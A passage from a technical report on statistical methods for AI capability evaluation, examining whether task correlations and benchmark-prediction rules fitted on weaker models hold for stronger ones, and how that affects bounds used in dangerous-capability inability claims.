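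Kearns then tested how well the relationships between subtasks extend to higher scores. For each subtask, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, fitted the relationship on the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error on the stretched scale rose from 0.86 to 1.16 for the top scores. The error fell on 13 subtasks and rose on six. Most of the increase came from Temporal sequences, where the error rose from 1.7 to 5.9, and Web of lies, where it rose from 0.5 to 4.8.

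Most relationships between subtasks therefore held up, but the failures were large. At least one was unexpected, because web of lies had been easier than average to predict among the lower scores. Kearns divided the models by their score on the subtask in question, so the test doesn't cleanly separate weak models from strong ones. The top 20% will include some that were merely lucky on that subtask, which makes the errors look worse.

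Epoch AI's correlations between whole benchmarks cover more recent and more capable systems. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same subject area and 0.68 between benchmarks in different areas, so a model's score on a mathematics test predicts its coding score nearly as well as its score on another mathematics test. However, some of the individual correlations are based on as few as five models, and with five models even a rank correlation of 0.9 is not statistically significant at the 5% level (two-sided).

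In a shorter account of the same analysis, Epoch AI says that pooling old and new models helps explain high correlations on some benchmarks where current models differ, such as FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. An evaluator who applied those correlations to a new frontier model would overestimate how closely its results on different tasks should agree.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one underlying dimension approximates scores on 39 benchmarks well. It calls the main remaining difference "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. If one developer's models have a recognisable profile, the pattern of scores depends partly on who trained the models and could change when that developer changes its methods.

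### From leaderboard scores to dangerous-capability tests

Correlations between benchmark scores are not estimates of the correlations between individual tasks. Each of the leaderboard's six scores is an average over many questions, and averaging removes most of the variation specific to a question. Suppose every pair of questions has correlation r. The covariance between two averages of m different questions is then rσ², and the variance of each average is σ²[1 + (m − 1)r]/m, so the correlation between them is

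mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

MMLU-Pro has about 860 questions in each of 14 subjects, and Sha and Zhao found an average rank correlation of 0.95 between subjects. A correlation of only 0.02 between questions would produce that figure, and a correlation of 0.2 would raise it only to 0.995. Although these subject correlations are close, sixty questions would give as much information as about 26 independent ones if the correlation between questions were 0.02, but only about 5 if it were 0.2. The U-shape in the leaderboard's six scores therefore shows that dependence can change direction, but we can't use it to estimate the correlation between tasks in a suite of sixty hacking tasks.

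The number of models also overstates the evidence. *AI Cartography*, which analyses more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, notes that many are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Kearns counts only 64 distinct architectures among the 4,576 models. If 500 models came in families of 50, and results within a family correlated at 0.5, they would provide about as much evidence on an average score as 20 unrelated models. The narrow intervals around Sha and Zhao's ratios do not account for the similarity between related models.

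*AI Cartography* also tested six ways that general and benchmark-specific abilities might explain results on individual questions. In all six, results on some questions were more correlated than predicted. These extra correlations are more relevant to an evaluator than correlations between benchmarks, because they may come from obstacles that the questions share. But the analysis pools weak and strong AI models, so it does not show whether the extra correlations persist as models improve.

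The leaderboard's strongest models are well behind today's frontier. Its operators stopped accepting models in March 2025 because the six benchmarks did not cover the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer systems. Its tests also include few of the obstacles that affect agents. On BBH, the software takes the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a model cannot refuse to answer, run out of time or use a tool incorrectly. SWE-bench is closer to a dangerous-capability suite because agents have to work with real software, but it has no tasks that a developer would train them to refuse. If refusals or faulty tools cause most of a frontier model's failures, correlations from the leaderboard could stay the same at every level of ability and still give the wrong effective task count.

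## Changes across successive generations of models

A target model is usually both newer and stronger than the models in the population. Its developer may have trained it differently, and it may run in a different harness, so dependence between tasks could change for reasons that sorting models by score would not reveal. One such change began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Three studies from 2026 order models by date, and their results seem to conflict. One finds that benchmarks become less correlated over time, another that tasks become more redundant, and the third that newer models gain slightly more on hard problems than their overall ability predicts.

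### Correlations between benchmarks by period

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, uses scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. The scores come mostly from developers' own reports, and more than half of the possible scores are missing. To compare periods, Krakauer uses MMLU, two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and a programming test (HumanEval), but only 22 models have scores on all four.

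| Release period | Models | Average correlation between benchmarks | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that all abilities rose together at first because developers followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, and that developers later specialised. A later version of *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence, cites the fall from 92% to 64% as evidence of increasing specialisation. It mentions the 39 models but not that the 64% comes from only four of them.

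Four models are too few to establish much about a correlation. The usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.43 runs from about −0.9 to 0.98, and a single correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

A first component that explains 64% of the variance is also close to what four unrelated benchmarks would produce with only four models. With four models, the squared correlation between two unrelated benchmarks averages 1/(4 − 1), or 1/3. In the correlation matrix, the squares of the four diagonal entries sum to 4, and the squares of the other 12 entries sum to 12/3 = 4 on average, so the squared eigenvalues sum to 8 on average. The eigenvalues themselves sum to 4, so the largest must average at least 8/4 = 2, which is half the variance. Its actual average is probably nearer 60% of the variance.

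Krakauer's permutation analysis does not support a second factor either. He ran 10,000 shuffles for each of seven sets of models and benchmarks, and the first component was larger than chance would produce in every set, while the second was in none. He could not run the analysis on the last period because four models are too few for four benchmarks, and he calls the apparent second factor there a descriptive observation. His main text gives that factor's eigenvalue as 1.88, but the eigenvalues behind that figure add up to 5.3 instead of 4. Rescaling them to add up to 4 gives about 1.4.

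The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on eight models in the first period and seven in the second. The permutation analysis shows that a general factor exists in each period, but not that it weakened between them. For a single pair of benchmarks, a drop in correlation from 0.90 among eight models to 0.73 among seven could easily occur by chance. Averaging over six pairs reduces this uncertainty only a little, because every correlation is calculated from the same few models.

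Krakauer also argues that models improving together over time cannot explain the fall in correlation, since each period covers only a few months. But the earlier period lasts thirteen months and the later one six. By his estimate, scores on MATH rose by 34 points a year, so the longer period probably covers a wider range of ability. In the additive formula, A/(A + S), the correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.73 if the spread of ability shrinks to 55% of its earlier value, even if the benchmarks relate to ability in the same way as before. Ceilings on the easier benchmarks could add to the fall.

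The decline nearly disappears when Krakauer pools the models. As he adds them in order of release, the first component always explains more than 90% of the variance on the four benchmarks, ending at 93%. He notes that the early models dominate this pool. When he subtracts a linear time trend from each benchmark, the first component's share falls to 81%, so part of the pooled correlation arises because newer models are better on all four benchmarks.

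He finds more signs of specialisation in a set of five benchmarks, which adds the science test GPQA Diamond. After he removes the first component, the remaining correlations average −0.24, which he takes as evidence of trade-offs that general ability had hidden. But all five benchmarks have almost the same weight on that component, so each model's remaining scores must sum to nearly zero. As with models grouped by their total score, that alone pushes the average correlation to about −1/4.

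### Testing whether hard tasks became easier for newer models

Psychologists have a more specific test for whether a task works the same way in two groups, which checks for differential item functioning. A question shows this if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. For example, a vocabulary question that uses cricket terms may be harder for Americans than for equally able British test takers. The test has to hold ability constant because a difference in pass rates could also mean that one group is more able.

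*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI models released before and after September 2024. It starts from the Rasch model, in which the log-odds that an AI model passes a task equal the AI model's ability minus the task's difficulty. If the Rasch model holds, each task has the same difficulty for old and new AI models, and only ability rises.

The first analysis used METR's results on tasks for which it is known how long humans take. The table gives the yearly change in success rates, in percentage points, and the Rasch model's predictions for the later period.

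| Time a human needs | Before September 2024 | After | After, as predicted by one rising ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

Growth in a single ability would produce most of the apparent shift in progress from short tasks to long ones, even if newer models had no new kind of skill. Success rates change fastest on tasks that models pass about half the time and slowly near 0% or 100%, so the fastest progress moves to longer tasks as ability grows.

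On tasks over four hours, models improved by 8 points a year more than predicted by assuming a single ability, and Meng and colleagues followed up this gap. The prediction was further off on tasks of one to four minutes, where models improved by 14 points a year less than predicted. A single ability is therefore a fair first approximation to METR's data, but not a close fit.

### The frozen-ability test on LiveCodeBench

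Meng and colleagues ran a stricter test on LiveCodeBench, which contains 1,055 programming contest problems. The contest organisers had already labelled 350 of them hard, so the labels do not depend on how AI models performed. Models write their answers without an agent harness. Of the 66 models in the data, 52 came out after the dividing date.

The researchers estimated each model's ability θ from the easy and medium problems only, then froze it. On the hard problems, they fitted

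log-odds of passing = αθ + c + δ × new

where c is a constant for each problem and "new" is 1 for models released after the dividing date and 0 for the rest. The term δ measures how much better newer models do on hard problems than their results on the other problems imply. Without freezing, a newer model's success on hard problems would raise its estimated ability and hide part of the effect.

The multiplier α describes how strongly results on hard problems depend on ability. Because newer models tend to be more capable, either a larger α or a larger δ can explain the same results, and the data could not reliably separate the two. Meng and colleagues therefore fixed α at several values and reported δ for each. Their best estimate of α is 0.83, which gives a δ of 0.74. For their main result they chose the more conservative value of 1, at which results on hard problems depend on ability as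 strongly as results on the others. This gives a δ of about 0.40, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. The effect would disappear if α were above about 1.22.

Resampling problems gives a 95% interval for δ of 0.16 to 0.67, and resampling models gives 0.09 to 0.60. Resampling the eleven model families gives an interval that includes zero. Before a small bias correction, the estimate was 0.45 with OpenAI's models and 0.15 without them. Comparing old and new models only within the same family gives about 0.52, so the effect isn't just due to different developers entering the data. But without OpenAI's models, this estimate is also weak, and its interval includes zero. The effect is therefore reasonably well established for these models and this kind of problem, but much less so for a new developer's models.

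### What the test implies for task dependence

A positive δ is evidence against measurement invariance, the condition that tasks relate to the underlying ability in the same way in every group of models. An evaluator who tested new models on easy and medium problems, then used older models' results to predict their success rate on hard ones, would have predicted 18% when the actual rate was 25%. If the problems measured a dangerous capability, that error would make the new models look safer than they are.

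However, δ describes only how often models pass, so it does not measure how many independent tasks the hard problems are worth. That number, the effective task count, depends on whether models pass and fail the same tasks together. The fitted equation assumes that results on different problems are independent for a model of given ability, so it has no term for a shared obstacle. α does affect how strongly tasks correlate across models, but Meng and colleagues set it by hand.

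The same rise in pass rates can come with more or less dependence between tasks, as in the earlier example of one shared requirement and many specific skills. If the older models each have half the specific skills and pass 18% of tasks, sixty tasks count as 2.5 independent ones. A rise to 25% would increase that count to 2.9 if more models met the shared requirement, but reduce it to 1.7 if the models had more of the specific skills instead.

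### The SWE-bench series

Sha and Zhao measured dependence more directly in 134 agents submitted to SWE-bench Verified at different dates. As the average share of bugs fixed rose from 25% to 66%, the participation ratio fell by 28%, which would mean the tasks had become more redundant. One of their figures instead shows a 17% fall and an early group that already fixed 40% of the bugs, so it evidently groups the agents differently.

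The decline disappeared when Sha and Zhao kept only the 70 tasks whose variance changed by less than 20% between the early and late agents. On these tasks the ratio moved between 13.6 and 18.2 with no trend. Kendall's τ was 0.05, compared with −0.56 for all 500 tasks.

This is good evidence that ceilings affected the original trend, but weaker evidence that dependence stayed constant. A τ of 0.05 with the reported p-value of 1.0 would fit a series of only seven points, where a trend needs a τ of at least 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. The 70 tasks may also be unusual, because their ratio is about twice the 7.9 for the full suite, and a smaller set of tasks would normally have a lower ratio. Agents from the same part of the series may differ less in general ability, which would also raise the ratio.

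Sha and Zhao then added one randomly chosen early agent to the late group, and the ratio rose in 86% of trials. They conclude that the ratio declined because the late agents are similar to one another, not because the benchmark changed permanently. The result shows that the ratio depends on which generations an evaluator includes, but the 86% does not measure how much the ratio rose. Adding any agent tends to raise the ratio slightly. On the curve that Sha and Zhao fitted to different numbers of agents, going from 67 agents to 68 adds about 0.01. A fair comparison would add another late agent instead and check how often that raises the ratio.

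The stronger evidence of a difference between generations comes from the principal components. The first is almost identical to an agent's overall success rate. The second, which explains 7.3% of the variance, separates agents from before and after the start of 2025, ranking a random pair with one agent from each period in the right order 97% of the time. Newer agents therefore solve a somewhat different mix of tasks, as well as more of them. Sha and Zhao attribute this to a change in how agents navigate a codebase, which could come from the model or the harness.

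### Harnesses that change along with the models

Each SWE-bench entry combines a model with a harness, and developers improved both over the same period. METR's data has the same problem. Meng and colleagues looked for a harness that had run both older and newer models on the longest tasks, but only one newer model qualified, and it was not a reasoning model. They found extra gains on hard tasks in both datasets, although the gains on SWE-bench were not statistically significant. They could not tell whether the gains came from the models or the harnesses.

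A change of harness can create correlations between tasks, just as mixing weak and strong models does. Suppose half the agents use an old harness, in which they pass any given task 10% of the time, and half use a new one, in which they pass 50%. Even if each agent's results are independent, the correlation between tasks across all the agents is 0.19, and sixty tasks would count as about five independent ones. Once every agent uses the new harness, the correlation drops to zero and the count returns to sixty, with the same models and tasks.

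Better models still score much higher when the harness stays the same. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, cites results for SWE-agent, a public harness, whose score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. Among models of similar strength, the harness can affect scores more than the model does. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Pro in the same harness, while Claude Opus 4.5's score differed by 9.5 points between two harnesses. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's success rate on 15 customer service tasks varied by up to 26.7 percentage points, or four tasks, depending on the harness.

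Which tasks an agent passes matters more for task dependence than its total score. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) separated the two measures using nearly 30,000 agent runs from nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 harnesses. They estimate an 84% probability that the relative difficulty of tasks varies more between harnesses than between models. A harness can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without improving its overall score.

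That probability leaves considerable doubt, and the data contain few direct comparisons. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. On the small version of SWE-bench Verified, only two of the 24 models ran in both harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the ranking of models, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates range from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one that tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. The interval for the lower estimate runs from almost zero to 0.58.

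Other studies suggest a smaller role for the harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) ran 25 combinations of models and harnesses on the same 107 medical tasks, three times each. The choice of model accounted for 58% of the variation in outcomes, the harness for 12%, and particular pairings of the two for another 12%, and the rest was variation between runs. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes a study by Ndzomga of 33 harnesses, in which changing the harness made scores harder to predict but left the ranking of models stable. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the harness affected the cost of running open-weight models more than their accuracy, but systems on that benchmark solve 87% to 99% of the tasks, which leaves little room for accuracy to vary.

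These findings are compatible because two harnesses can rank models in the same order and still lead to failures on different tasks. The pattern of failures determines the effective task count. The effect of the harness differs between benchmarks, so an evaluator would need to measure it on the suite they are using.

### Whether the three studies agree

Most of the apparent disagreement between the studies is about trends that don't hold up under closer checks. Krakauer's falling correlations would mean that tests had become more independent, but that trend depends on very few models and could come from a narrower range of ability. Sha and Zhao's falling participation ratio would mean the opposite, but it disappears on tasks with stable variance. Similarly, in Meng and colleagues' analysis of METR's data, one rising ability explains most of what looked like a change in the kind of progress.

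A modest difference remains in which tasks newer models pass. On LiveCodeBench, newer models have extra success on hard problems, and on SWE-bench, the second component separates agents by date. The LiveCodeBench result is better evidence about the models themselves because it involved no harness, but it covers only short contest problems.

The SWE-bench series gives a rough idea of how much the effective task count might have changed. If all pairs of the 70 stable tasks were equally correlated, ratios from 13.6 to 18.2 would correspond to correlations from 0.25 to 0.20. For sixty tasks, the design-effect count would then range from 3.9 to 4.6, and the bound after sixty failures from 54% to 48%. Such changes would hardly matter for an inability claim. But the calculation leaves out 430 of the 500 tasks, including those whose difficulty changed most, and it does not separate shared obstacles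 from general ability.

A better study would run old and new models in the same harness, on tasks that both groups sometimes pass and sometimes fail. This is no longer possible for many older models. Meng and colleagues note that developers have stopped serving the leading models from before September 2024, so researchers can compare them with newer ones only by using benchmark results from that time. Older models with downloadable weights remain available, but they were seldom the strongest of their generation.

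## Backtests that fit on weaker models and check on stronger ones

In a backtest, a researcher makes an estimate using only older models, then checks whether it holds for newer ones. The largest backtests on AI models come from attempts to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from a few dozen questions, because running it on thousands is expensive. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, call this benchmark prediction.

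Benchmark prediction tests whether relationships between questions hold for new models, because it uses those relationships to predict scores. If earlier models nearly always passed or failed questions A and B together, a researcher can ask a new model only question A and assume it would get the same result on question B. If the new model is stronger and would pass one question but fail the other, the predicted score will be wrong.

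### How benchmark prediction works

The researcher starts with a complete pass/fail matrix for the model population, picks a small set of questions, often 50, and fits a rule that converts results on those questions into a score for the whole benchmark. The target model then answers only those questions, and the rule predicts its full score. In a backtest, the researcher already has the target's full results and can compute the prediction's error.

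Vivek and colleagues introduced an early version, called anchor points, in 2024. It clusters questions by which models passed them and uses only the most central question in each cluster. The predicted score is the average result on these questions, weighted by cluster size. A variant uses regression instead of the weighted average.

The weights can make the predicted score badly wrong if the tasks in a cluster stop passing and failing together. Suppose 40 of 60 tasks form one cluster because they all need a skill that no weaker model has. A stronger model has the skill and passes 20 of the 40. The method tests it on only one of them and assumes the other 39 would have the same result, so the predicted score is 33 percentage points too high or too low.

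Another 2024 method, tinyBenchmarks by Maia Polo and colleagues, uses item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing. In the version that Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, describe, each AI model has an ability θ and each question has two constants, α and β, such that

log-odds of passing = αθ − β

The researcher estimates α and β from the model population. The target's results on the small set of questions determine its θ, and the formula then gives the target's chance of passing each of the other questions. The Rasch model used in CurveShift is the special case in which α is the same for every question. A combined version of tinyBenchmarks averages the formula's prediction with one from anchor points.

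### Predicting the scores of stronger models

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. They first used a random 75% of the models to predict the scores of the rest. They then made the task harder by using the lowest-scoring 50% of models to predict the top 30%, leaving out the middle 20%. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table shows the average error in percentage points for eight of the methods.

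| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
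| tinyBenchmarks | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined version | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The plain average is the target's pass rate on 50 random questions. It uses no data from other models, so it does about equally well in both settings. Compared with the plain average, regression cuts the error by more than a third when the new models resemble the old ones, but nearly triples it when they are stronger. None of the earlier methods consistently beat the plain average on stronger models, although the combined version of tinyBenchmarks came close.

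Asking more questions doesn't fix the regressions. Increasing the number from 50 to 200 cuts the error of the plain average by more than half, but it cuts the error of regression on random questions only from 13.6 to 11.1. Most of the regression's error must therefore come from the rule itself, not from chance in which questions are chosen.

Such a rule can fail when a stronger model passes questions that all the weaker models failed. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark are easy and half are hard, and weaker models pass some of the easy ones but none of the hard ones. A regression fit to their results predicts that a model's score is half its pass rate on easy questions. It gives the hard questions no weight because results on them never varied. A stronger model that passes all the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones scores 80%, but the regression predicts 50%.

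The prediction in this example would be 30 points too low even if the questions were independent for every model, weak or strong. A large prediction error can therefore come from hard questions becoming passable, from a change in which questions models tend to pass or fail together, or from both. The errors in the table don't separate these causes, so an evaluator can't use them to tell whether the effective task count has changed.

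### Similarity between models

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether predictions were worse for models with unfamiliar patterns of passes and failures. They measured similarity by how often a target and each model in the population matched in passing or failing a question, beyond the agreement expected by chance from the two models' scores. For almost every method except the plain average, less similar targets had larger errors. For regression on random questions, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

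This looks like better evidence that the relationships between questions matter, because the measure corrects for chance agreement. But the measure can't fully distinguish an unusual pattern of passes from a higher score. Suppose a weak model passes 30% of questions and a strong one passes 80%, including everything the weak one passes. They agree on 50% of the questions, compared with 38% expected by chance, so their similarity is (0.50 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 0.19. This is the highest similarity possible for two models with those scores, so the low value comes entirely from the difference in scores.

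### The corrected estimator

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that keeps the plain average and uses the other models only to adjust it. The method comes from a technique called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which statisticians use when some data are missing. For each target model, a regression predicts whether it will pass a question from which models in the population passed that question. The researcher fits the regression on the 50 questions that the target has answered and applies it to all N questions in the benchmark. With n questions answered, the estimate is

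pass rate on the sample + ((N − n)/N) × (average prediction on the other questions − average prediction on the sample)

Suppose a target passes 60% of 50 random questions from a benchmark of 1,000. If the regression predicts a pass rate of 58% on those 50 and 62% on the other 950, the sample was probably a little harder than the rest, so the estimate for the full benchmark rises to 60 + 0.95 × 4, or 63.8%. If the predictions are useless, the two predicted rates will differ only by chance and the estimate will stay close to the observed 60%.

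This method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the targets were stronger, but it reduced the error by only 12.6% on average, compared with 30.4% for similar models. With 200 questions, the reduction for stronger models was 2.3%.

These reductions roughly indicate how well the weaker models' results predict a stronger model's. On a large benchmark, the correction lowers the variance of the plain average by about the share of variation in the target's results that the regression predicts. An error reduction of 30.4% corresponds to a share of about one half, and 12.6% to about a quarter. The weaker models' failures therefore still help to predict which questions a stronger model will fail, but about half as well. Part of the drop may come from the smaller model population in the harder test, and part from the gap in pass rates, which limits how strongly results can correlate.

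### Training on the bottom 50% or 70%

Bowyer and colleagues repeated the exercise with seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, 30 models in the population and a tenth of the questions. Their own method chooses questions that reveal a lot about a model's overall score and little about each other. It then fits a regression that also takes account of pairs of questions. They used models from either the bottom 70% or the bottom 50% to predict the top 30%. These are the typical errors (root mean square) in percentage points:

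| Method | Similar models | From the bottom 70% | From the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined version | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| Plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Corrected estimator | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

These results mostly agree with the earlier ones, but they are not a fully independent check because they use leaderboard data that Zhang and colleagues prepared. Anchor points did much worse on stronger models this time. With only 30 weak models in the population, many hard questions may have no passes and fall into one large cluster, as in the example with 40 of 60 tasks.

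The 70% column leaves no gap between the models used to fit the rule and the ones it predicts, but the method's error still rose from 1.9 to 8.6. A prediction can therefore fail even when a new model isn't far ahead of the population.

It also ranked the strong models badly. It put about 8% of pairs in the wrong order when it learned from models similar to those it ranked, but 24% when it learned from the bottom half. Underestimating every strong model by the same amount would not have changed their order. The narrower range of scores among strong models doesn't explain the change either, since the plain average got about 12% of pairs wrong in both settings. The method must therefore have given some questions the wrong weight, perhaps because questions that separated weak models no longer separated strong ones.

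Choosing questions by their redundancy among weak models does not seem to have been the main problem. Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets had almost the same error on the top models, 11.2 points compared with 11.4. Both methods use regression to predict the score, and Bowyer and colleagues observe that their method tends to predict too low a score for the best models even in ordinary use. Too low a prediction is the more dangerous error when it supports a claim that a model cannot do something. They also advise against using the method on models much stronger or weaker than the population.

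On these question-and-answer tests, predictions transferred much better to new families of models than to more capable models. When Bowyer and colleagues left out a family, such as Qwen or Llama, and then predicted its scores, their method's error rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points. The corrected estimator was equally stable, and the error of the combined version of tinyBenchmarks rose slightly, from 2.3 to 2.6.

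### BayesAME and the case for borrowed information

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) disputes the pessimism about stronger models. Its method groups questions that exactly the same earlier models passed. It starts with a prior that the target model will do similarly on two groups if the earlier models did, then updates it as the target answers questions. It also uses these answers to adjust how strongly groups influence each other. Evidence about the target can therefore correct an estimate of dependence that came from earlier models.

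The test of BayesAME on stronger models used the ten best models as targets, left out the next 20% and drew the population from the rest. The main measure combines the errors for every possible number of questions, with more weight on larger numbers. With half the available weaker models and pass/fail scoring, BayesAME's combined error was 10% to 31% lower than the plain average's on six benchmarks, compared with 20% to 37% lower for similar models on the same benchmarks.

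A Bayesian version of the corrected estimator did nearly as well as BayesAME on stronger models, with errors 1% to 8% higher. Ordinary regression had 4 to 15 times the error of the plain average. The disagreement with Zhang and colleagues is therefore smaller than it first appears, since both studies find that regression fails on stronger models and that a method anchored to the target's own results can do somewhat better than the plain average.

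The remaining dispute is whether choosing questions carefully helps. BayesAME chooses the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, but it chooses at random when too many questions have identical results among the earlier models. This happened on four of the six benchmarks in the pass/fail test on stronger models. On the other two, choosing questions this way lowered the combined error by 5% and 9%. Gains were larger when the researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to the correct answer instead of by pass or fail. On the five benchmarks scored this way, the combined error for stronger models was 29% to 39% below that of the plain average.

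Little of this would help with a suite in which no earlier model has passed any task. All the tasks would have identical results and fall into one group, so BayesAME's estimate would equal the plain average of the target's results. If the target failed every task it tried, the estimate would be zero. The method also computes a 95% interval for the score and stops testing when the interval is narrow enough. But Cordero Encinar and colleagues judge this stopping rule by the size of the errors and the number of questions it needs, so an evaluator cannot tell from their results whether 95% of such intervals contain the true score.

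### Predictions from written solutions

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, uses information about how models solve tasks. This might separate strong models that pass every task in a benchmark and so can't be told apart by their scores. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the next. They counted a task as saturated if the three best earlier models all solved it, and estimated each new model's ability from the remaining, harder tasks.

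They then tried to predict that ability using only transcripts of saturated tasks that the model had solved. In the most successful method, a language model compared transcripts from two models and judged which showed more capability. The researchers converted these judgments into an ability estimate using the earlier models, whose abilities they knew. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones.

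That baseline is easy to beat, because new models are usually better than the average of the previous half-year. Extending the trend in ability would have been a harder comparison. Still, the method did best on the agent tasks most like dangerous-capability tests. Its error was 0.14 in coding, versus 2.14 for the baseline, and 0.26 in cybersecurity, versus 1.39. Its advantage was not statistically significant in science or mathematics.

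The method did less well in earlier periods, when the judges failed to beat the baseline in four of ten science and mathematics tests. The worst failure was in mathematics in early 2025, when the method used models from late 2024 to predict the ability of the first reasoning models. The squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose ability the method underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. If these units are log-odds, as in the Rasch model, the true chance of success was 48% to 69% on a task where the method implied 10%. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judges reduced the error only to 3.37.

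A large gain in ability alone did not cause such a failure. In the main test, the error of the pairwise judgments did not clearly increase with a new model's lead over the best earlier model, though 16 models are too few to rule out a moderate increase. The method also beat the baseline for all six closed-source models tested on coding, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Changes in how developers train models may therefore threaten this method more than ordinary gains in ability.

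The study is relevant because it covers several generations of models, and a method that worked for one half-year sometimes failed in the next. An evaluator who had checked the judges only on non-reasoning models would have had no warning of the failure in early 2025. The study does not test inter-task correlations, since the judges receive only solved tasks and never use the pattern of passes and failures.

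### How to test the bound directly

None of these four studies estimates an effective task count from weaker models and then checks how often the resulting bound fails for stronger ones. They mainly report average errors in a score or an ability estimate, whereas a 95% bound concerns rare cases. The questions are a random sample of the benchmark whose score the researcher wants to predict, so their plain average is an unbiased estimate of that score, however much the questions overlap. An inability claim lacks this advantage because a suite of hacking tasks is not a random sample of everything an attacker might try.

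A direct test could use an ordinary skill, such as programming, in which newer models pass a fair share of tasks. It would need many families of similar tasks, for example 40 families of 15, with results for older and newer models in the same harness. The steps would be as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off date. Using only models released before it, estimate how strongly results correlate within a family once each model's overall success rate is taken out.
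2. Use that correlation to compute the upper bound on the overall success rate that 15 failures in one family would support.
3. For each newer model, find the families in which it failed all 15 tasks. For each family, measure the model's success rate on the other 39.
4. Take the cases in which the success rate on the other families is above the bound. If the bound is sound, the model should have failed the whole family in no more than 5% of them.

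The held-out tasks have to come from other families. If a missing skill makes a model fail 15 tasks in one family, the model will probably fail further tasks from that family too, so even a bound that ignored dependence would look accurate. But the inability claim is about the wider domain, where the missing skill may not matter.

Counting the bound's errors only among task families that the model failed completely would be misleading, so step 4 counts them differently. Suppose a model passes 20% of tasks and all tasks are independent. It has a 3.5% chance of failing 15 in a row, and the bound after 15 failures is 18%, which is below the true rate. An evaluator who looked only at families with 15 failures out of 15 would therefore find the bound wrong every time, although it is working as intended.

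The beta-binomial model gives a rough estimate of how large the test has to be. If the correlation within families is 0.2 among older models, 15 failures give an upper bound of about 40% on the success rate. If the correlation is 0.4 for a newer model, the bound should be about 60%. A newer model with a true success rate of 40% would then fail every task in about 16% of families, instead of the 5% expected at a correlation of 0.2. With 40 unrelated families and one such model, a test at the 5% significance level would have roughly a 78% chance of detecting the difference. Adding models would help less than adding families, because related models are likely to fail the same families.

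Two further checks would show why a bound failed. The first applies the bound to older models that the evaluator left out of the estimate. If it fails for them too, the problem is the statistical method, such as the assumption of a beta distribution, rather than a lack of transfer. The second recomputes the bound with a correlation measured on the newer models. If the new bound holds, a change in dependence caused the failure. This check would separate dependence from difficulty, which average prediction errors cannot do.

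Researchers could try a first version of the backtest on coding benchmarks that already have public results for each task. Multiple-choice tests would be unsuitable, because a model that guesses among four options has only about a 1% chance of getting 15 questions in a row wrong. Researchers should repeat the backtest with several cut-off dates, including one just before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, because the saturation study found its largest errors at that transition.

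## What this means for inability claims about frontier systems

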